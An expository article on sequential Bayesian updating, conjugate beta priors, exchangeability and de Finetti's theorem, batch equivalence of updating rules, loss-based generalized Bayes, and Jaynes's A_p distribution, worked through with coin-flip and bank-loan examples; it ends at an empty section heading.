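# Sequential Bayesian Updating and Sufficient Statistics

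## Bayes' rule, models and the coin example

Sequential Bayesian updating is a way of learning from observations as they arrive. A reasoner starts with a probability distribution over an unknown quantity and revises it after each observation, using the revised distribution as the starting point for the next. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the observations, such as a count or an average, that keeps all their information about the unknown quantity, given a model of how the observations arise. Both ideas concern how much information about past observations a reasoner has to store.

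The subject goes back to Thomas Bayes's *An Essay Towards Solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, published in 1763 and reprinted in the journal *Resonance* in 2003. The essay opens with the problem of finding the chance that an event's probability in a single trial lies between any two chosen values, given how many times the event has happened and failed to happen. Tossing a coin of unknown bias is about the simplest example.

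### One flip

The probability that the coin lands heads is θ, a number between 0 and 1 that the reasoner does not know. θ is a parameter, meaning a quantity that determines the probabilities of the observations within a model. In the coin model, every flip lands heads with probability θ and tails with probability 1 − θ.

Before the first flip, the reasoner needs a prior, a probability distribution over θ. Suppose she has no reason to favour any value and takes the uniform prior, whose density is 1 between 0 and 1, so intervals of equal length get equal probability. For example, she gives probability 0.1 to θ lying between 0.2 and 0.3, and probability 1/2 to the coin favouring heads.

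The coin lands heads. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, regarded as a function of θ, and for a single head it is just θ. (A coin with θ = 0.9 makes a head three times as probable as a coin with θ = 0.3.) Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the prior to give the posterior, the distribution over θ after the data:

posterior density = likelihood × prior density ÷ probability of the data

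The denominator is the likelihood averaged over the prior, which for one head is ∫θ dθ from 0 to 1, or 1/2. The posterior density is therefore θ × 1 ÷ (1/2) = 2θ, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 2. The probability that the coin favours heads has risen from 1/2 to 3/4, and the probability that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.3 has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05.

If she knew θ, the probability of heads on the next flip would be θ. She does not, so she averages θ over the posterior and gets ∫θ × 2θ dθ = 2/3. This average is the posterior predictive, the probability of the next observation given the past ones. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, contrast it with the standard frequentist practice of plugging a single estimate of the parameter into the model. After one flip, the observed frequency of heads is 100 per cent, so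 a forecaster who plugged it in would be certain of another head. The Bayesian average is only 2/3 because it still gives some weight to coins that favour tails.

### The beta distribution

Each further head multiplies the density by θ, and each tail multiplies it by 1 − θ. A reasoner who starts from the uniform prior will therefore always hold beliefs of one shape, some power of θ times some power of 1 − θ. That shape is the beta distribution. Beta(a, b), for positive a and b, has a density proportional to

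θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

with a constant in front that makes the total probability 1. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and the line 2θ is Beta(2, 1).

Updating now takes no calculus. A head raises the exponent of θ by one, so Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + 1, b), and a tail changes it to Beta(a, b + 1). The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). This is also the probability that the next flip lands heads, because the probability of heads given θ is θ.

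| Flip | Beliefs about θ | Probability that the next flip lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 |
| heads | Beta(2, 1) | 2/3 |
| heads | Beta(3, 1) | 3/4 |
| tails | Beta(3, 2) | 3/5 |

A prior from a family that updating never leaves is a conjugate prior, and the beta family is conjugate for coin flips.

The Beta family can represent a good range of opinions. QuantEcon's *Introduction to Bayesian Methods* compares several examples, including Beta(0.5, 0.5), which concentrates near 0 and 1, Beta(2, 5), which favors low values, and Beta(8, 3), which favors high ones. The sum a + b matters as well as the ratio of a to b, because a larger sum makes the beliefs harder to change. After one head, a reasoner with Beta(1, 1) raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, while a reasoner with Beta(50, 50) raises it only from 1/2 to 51/101.

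The lecture's main example replaces the coin with a bank lending in a new market, where θ is the unknown default rate. The bank starts with a Beta(2, 5) prior, so it expects about 29 per cent of loans to default. In one of the exercises, it then observes 200 loans, of which 26 default. Adding the 26 defaults to the first parameter and the 174 other loans to the second gives Beta(28, 179), with a mean of 28/207, or 13.5 per cent. The prior still pulls the estimate about half a percentage point above the observed rate of 13 per cent.

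With a uniform prior, r heads and s tails give a Beta(r + 1, s + 1) posterior, and the probability that the next flip is heads is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. In *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt assume that the flips are independent with the same unknown chance of heads, and that every value of that chance has equal prior density. People tend to forget the second assumption. In 1928, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti complained that the formula was "frequently used (and even abused)", although it is exact only for the uniform prior.

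### Independent given θ, dependent without it

A first head can make a second more probable even though a coin has no memory. nLab's *de Finetti's theorem*, an entry in a collaborative mathematics wiki, explains that past flips are evidence about the coin's bias θ, so they help predict future flips when the bias is unknown. Once θ is known exactly, past flips give no further information about future ones, a property called conditional independence.

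A reasoner with a uniform prior on θ considers two flips more likely than not to agree, although nothing physical connects them. For a fixed θ, the probability of two heads is θ², and averaging this over the prior gives ∫θ² dθ = 1/3. Two independent flips, each with probability 1/2 of heads, would give 1/4. Two tails also have probability 1/3, while heads–tails and tails–heads have probability 1/6 each.

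The effect also occurs with just two possible coins instead of a continuum. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012), a page of Cosma Shalizi's online notebooks, uses one coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time and another that does so 25 per cent of the time, each equally likely to be the coin in hand. The probability of heads on the first flip is 1/2. After one head, the odds are 3 to 1 that the coin is the 75 per cent one, and the probability of another head rises to 5/8. After three heads in a row, the odds are 27 to 1 and the probability is about 0.73. The probability can never exceed 0.75, because neither coin has a higher chance of heads.

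As Fortini and Petrone point out in general terms, a Bayesian who treats the flips as unconditionally independent is committed to p(next flip | past flips) = p(next flip), so she learns nothing about the next flip from any number of past ones. A Bayesian who learns from the flips treats them as dependent because each gives her information about the others. This dependence is a property of her probabilities, and the flips need not physically affect one another.

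### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

So far we have started with the parameter and derived the dependence between flips from it. De Finetti worked in the other direction. He wanted to start from probabilities for things people can observe, which include heads and tails but not the bias θ.

He started from a symmetry called exchangeability. A sequence of observations is exchangeable, for a given reasoner, if rearranging any finite number of them leaves their joint probability unchanged. The coin with a uniform prior has this property. Heads–heads–tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Heads–tails–heads has different factors but the same probability, 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12, and tails–heads–heads also has probability 1/12.

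De Finetti illustrated exchangeability with examples in the same 1928 congress report, which Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) translated in *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*. Throws of a coin or a die are exchangeable, even if one doubts that the coin is fair, and so are spins of a roulette wheel. Three other sequences are not exchangeable, because their order is informative: one marksman's shots at a target, since he improves with practice and then tires; rainy and dry days, which come in spells; and the days on which a neighbour shaves, which come at regular intervals. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, gives a medical example. One would hesitate to treat patients' responses to a drug as exchangeable across different doses, sexes and ethnic groups, but might well do so among patients who share all three.

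De Finetti's theorem concerns infinite exchangeable sequences. In plain words, if a reasoner regards an endless series of flips as exchangeable, then her probabilities are exactly those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed unknown bias, has a prior over that bias, and takes the flips to be independent given it. In symbols, there is one distribution π over θ such that every particular sequence of n flips with h heads has probability

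∫θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dπ(θ)

The theorem also gives θ a meaning in terms of observations, since θ is the limit of the frequency of heads as the number of flips grows. The prior is then the reasoner's opinion about that long-run frequency.

De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite exchangeable sequence. *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (2026) repeats a counterexample for finite sequences from the statistician Persi Diaconis, in which two flips always differ and heads–tails and tails–heads are equally probable. Swapping the flips doesn't change the probabilities, so the pair is exchangeable, but no prior over θ can reproduce it. Two heads have probability zero, so the average of θ² must be zero. This means θ is 0 with certainty, and the first flip could never land heads. The theorem still holds approximately for a few flips taken from a long finite exchangeable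 sequence.

Bernardo reads the theorem as "requiring a Bayesian approach", since it implies that anyone who judges the observations exchangeable has a prior. Shalizi, who is not a Bayesian, finds the theorem's statistical uses less than compelling. Bernardo's conclusion follows only for someone who has already agreed to put a joint probability on all the flips, which a frequentist declines to do. Even for a Bayesian, as Bernardo points out, the theorem shows that a prior exists but doesn't specify which one. Fortini and Petrone also caution against reading the theorem literally. For an urn of unknown composition, it describes the draws as though someone had first picked the composition at random from the prior. In fact the composition is fixed, and the prior describes the reasoner's information about it.

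### A theorem and a norm

Bayes' rule is hard to dispute because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(A | B) is defined as P(A and B)/P(B), so P(A and B) equals both P(A | B)P(B) and P(B | A)P(A). Dividing by P(B) gives the rule, P(A | B) = P(B | A)P(A)/P(B). All the probabilities in it belong to one person at one time. For example, before any flip, the reasoner with the uniform prior already assigns probability 2/3 to heads on the second flip, supposing the first lands heads.

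Nothing in the rule tells her what to believe once the first head has actually appeared. For that she needs a second principle, conditionalization: on learning E with certainty, and nothing else, the new probability of any hypothesis H should be the old probability of H given E. The entry *Conditionalization*, written for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, stresses the difference. Bayes' theorem is a mere consequence of the definition of conditional probability, while conditionalization is a norm that governs a person's degrees of belief at different times. (Jeffrey conditionalization extends it to evidence that falls short of certainty.)

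The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the norm into two steps. The first sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, and the second scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. For two flips, the prior probabilities were 1/3 for heads–heads, 1/6 for heads–tails, 1/6 for tails–heads and 1/3 for tails–tails. If the first flip lands heads, the last two possibilities drop to zero. Doubling the other two gives 2/3 and 1/3, so heads–heads remains twice as probable as heads–tails.

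A reasoner who saw the head and then settled on 1/2 for the next flip, instead of the 2/3 that Bayes' rule gives, would break no law of probability, because her new beliefs are consistent with each other. According to *Dutch book arguments and consistency*, Ian Hacking was the first to point this out, in 1967. The usual argument for following the rule anyway is a betting argument that David Lewis devised and Paul Teller reported in 1973. Suppose a bookmaker knows that she will move to 1/2 after a head. Before the first flip, he sells her two bets. The larger one costs $8 and pays $12 if the second flip lands heads, with her money back if the first lands tails. The smaller one costs $1 and pays $2 if the first flip lands heads. Both prices are fair by her current probabilities, including her conditional probability of 2/3 for a second head after a first. But she loses $1 overall however the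 first flip lands. If it lands tails, she gets the $8 back and loses the $1. If it lands heads, she wins $1 on the smaller bet, but she now values the larger one at only $6 and will sell it back at that price, for a loss of $2.

The argument works when the bookmaker can foresee someone's departure from the norm. This leads to a widely recognised objection, reported in *Conditionalization*, that the argument shows at most that one should plan to conditionalize, which is again a requirement on beliefs at a single time. The entry also raises a doubt about whether bets priced by beliefs held at two different times should be assessed together. Other philosophers argue from accuracy instead of money, and some claim to justify the norm for how beliefs change over time. Most Bayesians accept that norm for one reason or another, and without it we would have no justification for using yesterday's posterior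 as today's prior.

After its 200 loans, the bank has a posterior, which in this model is specified by two numbers, 28 and 179. It also has a file recording which loans failed and in what order. Under the norm, may the bank keep only the posterior and discard the file before the next loan falls due?

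## Why updating one observation at a time gives the same answer as updating all at once

The bank may discard the file if its loans are independent of one another given the default rate. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every model and then uses conditional independence to simplify it.

### The proof

Write x₁…xₙ for the observations so far and xₙ₊₁ for the new one. Given the past, we can split the joint probability of θ and the new observation in two ways. It equals the probability of θ times the probability of the new observation given θ. It also equals the probability of the new observation times the probability of θ given that observation. Setting the two products equal and dividing gives

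p(θ | x₁…xₙ₊₁) = p(xₙ₊₁ | θ, x₁…xₙ) × p(θ | x₁…xₙ) ÷ p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ)

This is Bayes' rule with every term conditioned on the earlier observations. It holds however strongly the observations depend on each other. Berman, Heckman and Klinger (2022), in *On the Dynamics of Inference and Learning*, write the recursion in this general form, for blocks of new data as well as single observations, and assume independence only afterwards.

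The old posterior, p(θ | x₁…xₙ), already takes the place of the prior. But the factor multiplying it, p(xₙ₊₁ | θ, x₁…xₙ), is also conditioned on the earlier observations, so the bank might have to look in the file to calculate it.

Conditional independence removes the past from that factor and leaves p(xₙ₊₁ | θ), so

new posterior ∝ p(xₙ₊₁ | θ) × old posterior

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". We can drop the denominator because it doesn't depend on θ, and restore it at the end by making the total probability 1.

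After one observation, the posterior is proportional to p(x₁ | θ) × prior. After two, it is proportional to p(x₂ | θ) × p(x₁ | θ) × prior, and after n, it is proportional to the prior times all n likelihoods. Under conditional independence, the product of the likelihoods is the probability of the whole data set given θ. Batch updating, which applies Bayes' rule once to all the data, therefore gives a posterior proportional to the same function of θ. Since both posteriors have total probability 1, they are the same distribution.

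The argument doesn't require the observations to have the same distribution. Suppose θ is the chance that a loan defaults in any one year, and that the years are independent given θ. A one-year loan is repaid with probability 1 − θ, and a two-year loan with probability (1 − θ)². If a bank starts with a Beta(2, 5) prior and sees one loan of each kind repaid, its posterior is Beta(2, 6) after the one-year loan and Beta(2, 8) after the two-year loan. Updating on both loans at once uses the likelihood (1 − θ)³, which also gives Beta(2, 8). For each update, the bank needs to know the length of the new loan to calculate the likelihood, but it doesn't need to know anything about the earlier loans.

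### The same argument for predictions

To predict the next observation, the reasoner averages over the posterior:

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ) = ∫ p(xₙ₊₁ | θ, x₁…xₙ) × p(θ | x₁…xₙ) dθ

The earlier observations again appear in both factors, and conditional independence removes them from the first. This leaves the likelihood of the next observation, averaged over the latest posterior. Sequential and batch updating give the same posterior, so they also give the same predictions.

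The posterior predictive is also the denominator in the update. Each time the reasoner updates, she divides by the probability that she had given to what then happened. If she multiplies these one-step predictions together, she gets the probability of the whole data set:

p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) = p(x₁…xₙ)

This holds with or without conditional independence, since each factor is a ratio whose denominator cancels the numerator of the factor before it.

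The coin shows all of this at once. Starting from a uniform prior, the reasoner sees heads, heads, tails, heads.

| Flip | Probability she had given to it | Product so far | Posterior density |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2θ |
| heads | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3θ² |
| tails | 1/4 | 1/12 | 12θ²(1 − θ) |
| heads | 3/5 | 1/20 | 20θ³(1 − θ) |

A batch reasoner looks at the four flips together. Their likelihood is θ³(1 − θ), and its average over the uniform prior is ∫θ³(1 − θ) dθ = 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20. Dividing the likelihood by 1/20 gives the posterior density 20θ³(1 − θ), which is Beta(4, 2). Both reasoners assign probability 4/6, or 2/3, to heads on the next flip.

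The number in front of each density is one over the product of the divisors so far. The sequential reasoner divides by 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and then 3/5, which is the same as the batch reasoner's single division by 1/20.

The running product also lets her compare models without going back to the data. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair gives the four flips a probability of 1/16, compared with her 1/20. The ratio of the two, 5/4, is a Bayes factor, the number by which evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses. These flips slightly favour a fair coin over a coin of unknown bias, even though three of the four landed heads.

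### Batch equivalence, order independence and prior sufficiency

People often confuse three properties of an updating rule. Batch equivalence means that updating on one observation at a time leads to the same final beliefs as updating on all of them at once. Order independence means that the order of the observations doesn't affect the final beliefs. Prior sufficiency means that the next posterior depends only on the latest posterior and the new observation.

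Bayes' rule has all three when the observations are independent given θ. Other cases separate them.

| Rule | Batch equivalence | Order independence | Prior sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, independent given θ | yes | yes | yes |
| Bayes' rule, with a clerk who copies | yes | no | no |
| Bayes' rule with a cap on each Bayes factor | no | yes | yes |
| Moving halfway to the Bayesian posterior | no | no | yes |

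A clerk has to flip a coin three times and record the results, but if the first flip lands heads, he copies it into the third line instead of flipping again. The reasoner knows this and starts from a uniform prior. Her posterior after two lines is Beta(2, 2), whether they are heads–tails or tails–heads. Suppose the third line then shows heads. After heads–tails it is a copy, so she stays at Beta(2, 2), but after tails–heads it is a real flip, so she moves to Beta(3, 2). Prior sufficiency fails because the same posterior and the same new entry lead to different results. Order independence fails too, because the two records contain the same entries in a different order but give different posteriors. Batch equivalence still holds by the general identity, as long as she conditions the likelihood of each entry on the earlier ones.

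A cautious juror never lets a single piece of evidence multiply the odds of guilt by more than 10. Two independent pieces of evidence have Bayes factors of 8 and 5. If the juror hears them separately, in either order, the odds go up by a factor of 40. If the prosecutor presents them together as one piece of evidence, the cap reduces the combined factor from 40 to 10. Prior sufficiency holds because the juror's next odds depend only on the current odds and the new evidence, but the result still depends on how the prosecutor groups the evidence.

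The halfway rule comes from a model of non-Bayesian learning by the economists Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, in which a person's new belief is a weighted average of her old belief and the Bayesian posterior. Cripps (2018), in *Divisible Updating*, applies it to someone waiting for a bus. Suppose she thinks the service is equally likely to be good or bad. The probability that no bus comes in a given minute is 0.2 if the service is good and 0.8 if it is bad. After one minute without a bus, a Bayesian would lower the probability of good service from 0.5 to 0.2, but she moves only halfway, to 0.35. After a second minute without a bus, she applies the rule again and reaches about 0.23.

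A second passenger, with the same prior and the same rule, arrives at this point and hears that no bus has come for two minutes. The Bayesian posterior on both minutes together is 1/17, so moving halfway there from 0.5 gives a belief of about 0.28. The two passengers now have the same evidence but different beliefs. The first needed to remember only her current belief, but as Cripps points out, anyone who wants to predict that belief also has to know how often she updated.

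Order also matters under this rule. In another example, from the 2020 version of the paper, Cripps uses signals of −1, 0 and +1 whose probabilities are reversed between two states. For instance, they could be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 in the first state and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 in the second. One −1 and one +1 cancel exactly, so a reasoner who processes the pair together should stay at 0.5. A halfway updater gives the first state a probability of 0.516 if she sees −1 and then +1, and 0.484 if she sees them in the opposite order. Even if she designed her rule to ignore uninformative evidence, it doesn't do so when the evidence arrives in pieces.

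Cripps also proves that order independence and batch equivalence are the same requirement, given that the labels of the signals don't matter. This is consistent with the juror example because the juror is indifferent only to the order of separate pieces of evidence, while Cripps uses a stronger notion of order independence. Suppose a signal can take the values 1, 2 or 3. One procedure first reveals whether it is 1 and, if it isn't, then reveals which of the others it is. The reversed procedure first reveals the value if it is 2 or 3, and otherwise reports that it is neither. That first stage always identifies the value, so the reversed procedure is a one-step update. Requiring the two orders to agree therefore means requiring a two-step update to agree with a one-step update.

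### How general the theorem is

*Batch Learning Equals Online Learning in Bayesian Supervised Learning* (Lê, 2026) traces the study of updating conclusions one observation at a time to Abraham Wald's sequential analysis in the 1940s. Rudolf Kálmán's filter, which tracks a moving quantity, made the method practical around 1960, and Dennis Lindley and Adrian Smith's work on hierarchical models helped formalise it in the 1970s.

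The proof above multiplies likelihoods, so it applies only to models that have them. Likelihoods are probabilities for discrete data and usually densities for continuous data, but some models have neither. For example, the bank may want to learn the entire distribution of losses on its bad loans without assuming anything about its shape. The true distribution might put positive probability on any single amount, and no single reference measure gives a density to every such distribution.

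Lê proves that batch and sequential updating agree even when the model has no densities, provided the observations are conditionally independent. The setting is supervised learning, where each observation is a label attached to a known input, and the label's distribution may vary with the input. Instead of multiplying and dividing densities, Lê defines the posterior using the joint distribution of θ and the data, which the prior and the model determine. A posterior is any rule that assigns beliefs about θ to each data set and, combined with the marginal distribution of the data, reproduces this joint distribution. Lê then checks that the posterior built one step at a time meets this definition. The definition doesn't determine the posterior on collections of data sets with total probability zero, so the two methods may disagree there.

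One of Lê's examples is the Dirichlet process, a standard prior for an unknown distribution. A reasoner describes it by spreading some weight over the possible values. When she observes a value, she adds one unit of weight at that value, and after n observations she has added n units. With only two possible values, the Dirichlet process reduces to the beta distribution.

Bannai and Kurisaki (2026), in *Bayesian Filters via the Stochastic Category*, derive a matching result, which they call Bayesian coherence, without using densities. To guarantee that a posterior exists, they require θ to lie in a well-behaved space, such as the real numbers or vectors of real numbers. Their proof uses the fact that conditioning on one observation and then on another is the same as conditioning on the pair. They also identify exactly where the proof needs conditional independence. The first observation may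 be related to θ in any way, but given θ, the second must not depend on the first. The elementary proof used the same condition to remove past observations from the likelihood.

Lê's recursion for predictions is perhaps more surprising, because it can produce a forecast without computing a posterior over θ. The reasoner starts with the joint distribution of all the observations, including the ones she wants to predict. She then conditions on the known observations one at a time, and each step leaves a joint distribution over one fewer observation. After the last step, the remaining distribution is the posterior predictive.

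For example, suppose she wants to predict the third flip after two heads. Under the uniform prior, three heads and three tails each have probability 1/4, and the other six sequences have probability 1/12 each. First she conditions on the second flip being heads. That leaves four possibilities for the first and third flips, with probability 1/2 for two heads and 1/6 for each of the others. Then she conditions on the first flip being heads. The odds of heads to tails on the third flip are now 1/2 to 1/6, or 3 to 1, so the probability of heads is 3/4. This matches the mean of Beta(3, 1), although she did not use θ after computing the starting probabilities.

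In Gaussian process regression, a method for learning an unknown function from noisy measurements, this recursion replaces the inversion of an n × n matrix with n rounds of simpler multiplications. Lê calls it much simpler and faster. It is certainly simpler, but whether it is faster is less clear, because each round updates a whole table of covariances and the total number of multiplications still grows roughly with the cube of n.

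### Other rules with batch equivalence

Batch equivalence also holds for a large family of updating rules other than Bayes' rule, which weakens it as an argument for being a Bayesian. Cripps, who calls the property divisible updating, works out which rules have it.

The theorem has four axioms. Evidence that is equally probable in every state leaves beliefs unchanged. Only the probabilities of the signals matter, and their labels do not. Breaking a signal into parts and updating on each part gives the same result as updating once. Finally, there is at least one starting belief from which suitable evidence could lead to any other belief, and to each of them in only one way. (All the beliefs here give every state some probability.)

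A rule satisfies these axioms if and only if it works in three steps. The reasoner translates her belief into a "shadow prior", using some fixed one-to-one mapping F. She updates the shadow prior by Bayes' rule. Then she translates the result back with the inverse of F. In symbols, if μ is her belief and p lists the probability of the signal in each state, her new belief is

F⁻¹( F(μ) × p ÷ total )

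where the multiplication goes state by state and the total makes the shadow probabilities sum to 1. Bayes' rule is the case where F changes nothing.

Such a rule is batch equivalent because the reasoner converts her real beliefs back into shadow beliefs before each update, which always undoes the conversion she made after the previous one. Suppose the shadow odds are the square root of the real odds, and consider the two coins that land heads 75 and 25 per cent of the time. The reasoner starts at real odds of 1 to 1, so her shadow odds are also 1 to 1. A head multiplies the shadow odds by 3, and squaring the result gives real odds of 9 to 1 on the coin that favours heads, where a Bayesian would have 3 to 1. Before the second head, she takes the square root and returns to shadow odds of 3 to 1. The second head raises these to 9 to 1, so her real odds become 81 to 1. If she had processed both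 heads together, her shadow odds would have gone directly from 1 to 9, and her real odds would also have been 81 to 1.

The proof that there are no other rules of this kind uses the logarithm of the odds. For a Bayesian, evidence adds a number to the log odds. Divisibility requires that updating on evidence of size y + z in one step has the same effect as updating on z and then y. This is the translation equation, whose solutions were already known. The simplest is plain addition, which gives Bayes' rule, and the rest are addition on a relabelled scale.

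The reasoner who reached 81 to 1 overreacts to evidence because she in effect counts every flip twice. Economists have used this rule and weaker versions of it to model people who overreact or underreact to new information. Its general form raises each likelihood to a fixed power before applying Bayes' rule. Likelihoods can be distorted in many other ways, and the order of separate observations never affects the result, because numbers can be multiplied in any order. But Cripps shows that a fixed power is the only distortion of this type that is also batch equivalent.

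Some rules in the family are much worse. Cripps describes a "bad Bayesian" whose mapping F swaps the probabilities of two states. With the two coins, she becomes more confident in the tails-favouring coin every time she sees a head. She still reaches the same conclusion whether she updates sequentially or all at once. So does a dogmatist who never changes her mind, although the fourth axiom excludes such a rule. Batch equivalence therefore tests whether a rule is consistent with itself, and a rule can pass even if it updates in the wrong direction.

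Cripps shows in the 2018 version that, within the paper's framework, Bayes' rule is the only rule that meets both batch equivalence and one further condition. This condition requires a reasoner's current belief to equal the average of the beliefs she might hold after the next observation, weighted by how probable she thinks each observation is. Neither condition is enough alone. The overreacting reasoner fails the new one. Suppose she gives the heads-favouring coin a probability of 75 per cent. She expects heads with probability 0.625, which would take her to about 96 per cent, and tails with probability 0.375, which would take her to 25 per cent. The average is about 70 per cent, so she expects to lower her estimate before she has seen the next toss. The halfway rule meets the new condition, because it averages two beliefs that both meet it, but it fails batch equivalence.

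### Updating on losses instead of likelihoods

Cripps keeps the probabilities of the evidence but varies how the reasoner uses them. *A general framework for updating belief distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2016) addresses how to update without such probabilities. A statistician may want to learn one feature of a population, such as a mean, without modelling everything else about how the data arise. The paper's method replaces the likelihood with a loss function, ℓ(θ, x), which measures how badly the value θ fits the observation x, and adds up the losses from separate observations.

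The form of the update then follows from batch equivalence. Here is a simplified version of the argument. Suppose the update multiplies the prior by some function g of the loss. Two observations with losses a and b multiply it by g(a) × g(b) if the statistician takes them in turn, and by g(a + b) if she takes them together. For these to agree at all values of a and b, g has to turn sums into products, and the only well-behaved functions that do so are exponentials. The rule is therefore

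posterior ∝ exp(−η × loss) × prior

where η is a positive constant. Bissiri and colleagues don't assume at the outset that the update is a multiplication. As *A Robust Bayesian Exponentially Tilted Empirical Likelihood Method* (2018) explains, they choose the posterior that minimises a total of two costs, its expected loss on the data and a cost for moving away from the prior. The demand for coherence determines how to measure the second cost, and the exponential rule is the result. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood and η is 1, the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating.

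Suppose the bank wants to know the median number of days by which late borrowers miss a payment. A natural loss for a median is the distance |θ − x|. Three borrowers are 2, 3 and 40 days late, and we compare a median of 3 days with a median of 10. For the first borrower, the loss is 1 at θ = 3 and 8 at θ = 10, so it is 7 lower at 3. It is also 7 lower at 3 for the second borrower, but 7 higher for the third. Updating one borrower at a time therefore multiplies the odds on 3 by exp(7η) twice, then divides them by exp(7η) once. Updating on all three at once uses the total losses, 38 and 45, and multiplies the odds by exp(7η). The result is the same, and neither method requires the bank to specify the probability of a 40-day delay.

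The factor exp(7η) roughly doubles the odds when η = 0.1 and multiplies them by about 1,100 when η = 1. Both choices are batch equivalent, so the batch-equivalence requirement that fixed the exponential form doesn't determine η. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) treats this as a basic difference from ordinary Bayes, where the probability model sets the scale. In loss-based updating, the statistician chooses η as part of specifying her decision problem, and she needs some other reason for her choice.

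The argument also requires the losses to be additive. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) considers losses that depend on the current prior as well as on θ and the data. These losses change with each update, so they no longer simply add. The paper replaces ordinary addition with a version that re-evaluates the loss at each step. But that version presupposes a rule for getting from one step to the next, which gives the discussion, in the paper's words, "a circular feeling".

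## What has to be carried from one update to the next

Under conditional independence, the latest posterior can replace the past observations. This posterior is a joint distribution over everything the reasoner is unsure of, so it can take a lot of storage. Keeping only the current probability of the event she wants to predict is not enough for later updates, nor is keeping only a separate distribution for each unknown.

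### Why the current probability is not enough

The reasoners with Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) priors both started with a probability of 1/2 for heads, but seeing one head moved the first to 2/3 and the second only to about 0.505. If each had written down only "1/2" before the flip, nobody could tell from their notes how far either should move.

The notes don't record how spread out the beliefs are. Let m be the mean of a reasoner's distribution over θ and V its variance. After a head, her probability of another head is the average of θ² divided by the average of θ, which is (m² + V)/m, or m + V/m. The head has therefore raised her probability by V/m. The uniform distribution has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, so the increase is 1/6. Beta(50, 50) has the same mean but a variance of 1/404, so the increase is only 1/202. If she knows that the coin is fair, V = 0 and no flip changes her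 probability. If she knows that both faces are the same, and thinks heads and tails equally likely, V = 1/4 and a single flip makes her certain about all the others.

The mean and variance together are still not enough. Suppose one reasoner again thinks her coin is equally likely to be the 75 per cent one or the 25 per cent one, and another holds a Beta(1.5, 1.5) distribution. Both distributions have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/16.

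| Heads seen so far, with no tails | Probability of another head, two possible coins | Probability of another head, Beta(1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.885 |

The two reasoners assign the same probability to every possible sequence of up to three flips and first disagree about the fourth flip. After ten heads, the first reasoner's probability of heads has leveled off just below 0.75, while the second's is still rising.

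In general, the probability of another head after k heads is the average of θᵏ⁺¹ divided by the average of θᵏ. Predictions after longer runs therefore depend on the averages of higher powers of θ, and because θ lies between 0 and 1, the averages of all its powers determine its whole distribution. To make predictions after any future sequence, a reasoner has to keep the whole distribution or enough information to reconstruct it. In the beta family, two numbers are enough because she already knows the distribution's form.

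### Jaynes's A_p distribution

In a section of *Probability Theory* called "Memory Storage for Old Robots", Jaynes (1995) treats the question of what to carry forward as a problem of memory. He imagines a robot that reasons by the rules of probability and has seen a great deal of evidence about some proposition A, for example that the next coin flip will land heads. Storing all the evidence would take too much space, but storing only the probability of A would lose too much information.

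Jaynes's solution uses a family of propositions written A_p, one for each number p between 0 and 1. Roughly, A_p means that the probability of A is p regardless of anything else the robot may have learned. In symbols,

P(A | A_p, E) = p

where E is the robot's other evidence. The robot doesn't know which A_p is true, so it has a probability density over them. The mean of this density is the probability of A:

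P(A | E) = ∫ p × (density of A_p given E) dp

When new evidence F arrives, the robot updates the density by Bayes' rule, with P(F | A_p) as the likelihood, and discards F. The mean of the density gives the current probability of A, and the rest of its shape records how easily further evidence will change that probability.

This works only if E and F are conditionally independent given A_p, and Jaynes accepted that this will not always hold.

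Readers of the book disagree about what A_p means. For a coin, the simplest interpretation is that A_p is another notation for the statement θ = p. On this view, every textbook that puts a prior on a coin's bias already uses the A_p distribution, and Jaynes renamed it. Others think he was extending the idea to propositions without repeated trials, such as "there was once life on Mars", where p can't be a bias or a long-run frequency. They see the density as a compressed record of the evidence. On a third interpretation, p is the probability the robot would settle on after unlimited evidence, and the density describes its current expectations about p.

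For a coin, it makes no difference which interpretation is right, because a robot that watches endless flips ends up giving the next head a probability of θ. It does make a difference for Mars, where unlimited evidence would presumably settle whether there was life. On the last interpretation, all the weight is therefore at p = 0 and p = 1, and the density contains no more information than the single number P(A).

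If the density is treated as a compressed record, it can put weight on values of p between 0 and 1, but the definition of A_p then causes problems. Suppose the robot might find a fossil that would prove there was life. By definition, if A_0.3 is true, the probability of life is still 0.3 after the discovery, but the fossil would make it 1. The fossil must therefore have probability zero under every A_p with p below 1, so a robot that puts no weight on p = 1 has ruled out finding one. It is also hard to say how probable a weaker clue, such as methane, would be given A_0.3. With a coin, the model supplies P(F | A_p) for any sequence of flips. Without a model, the robot has to get these probabilities from somewhere else, and it's not obvious where.

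### Why a separate distribution for each unknown is not enough

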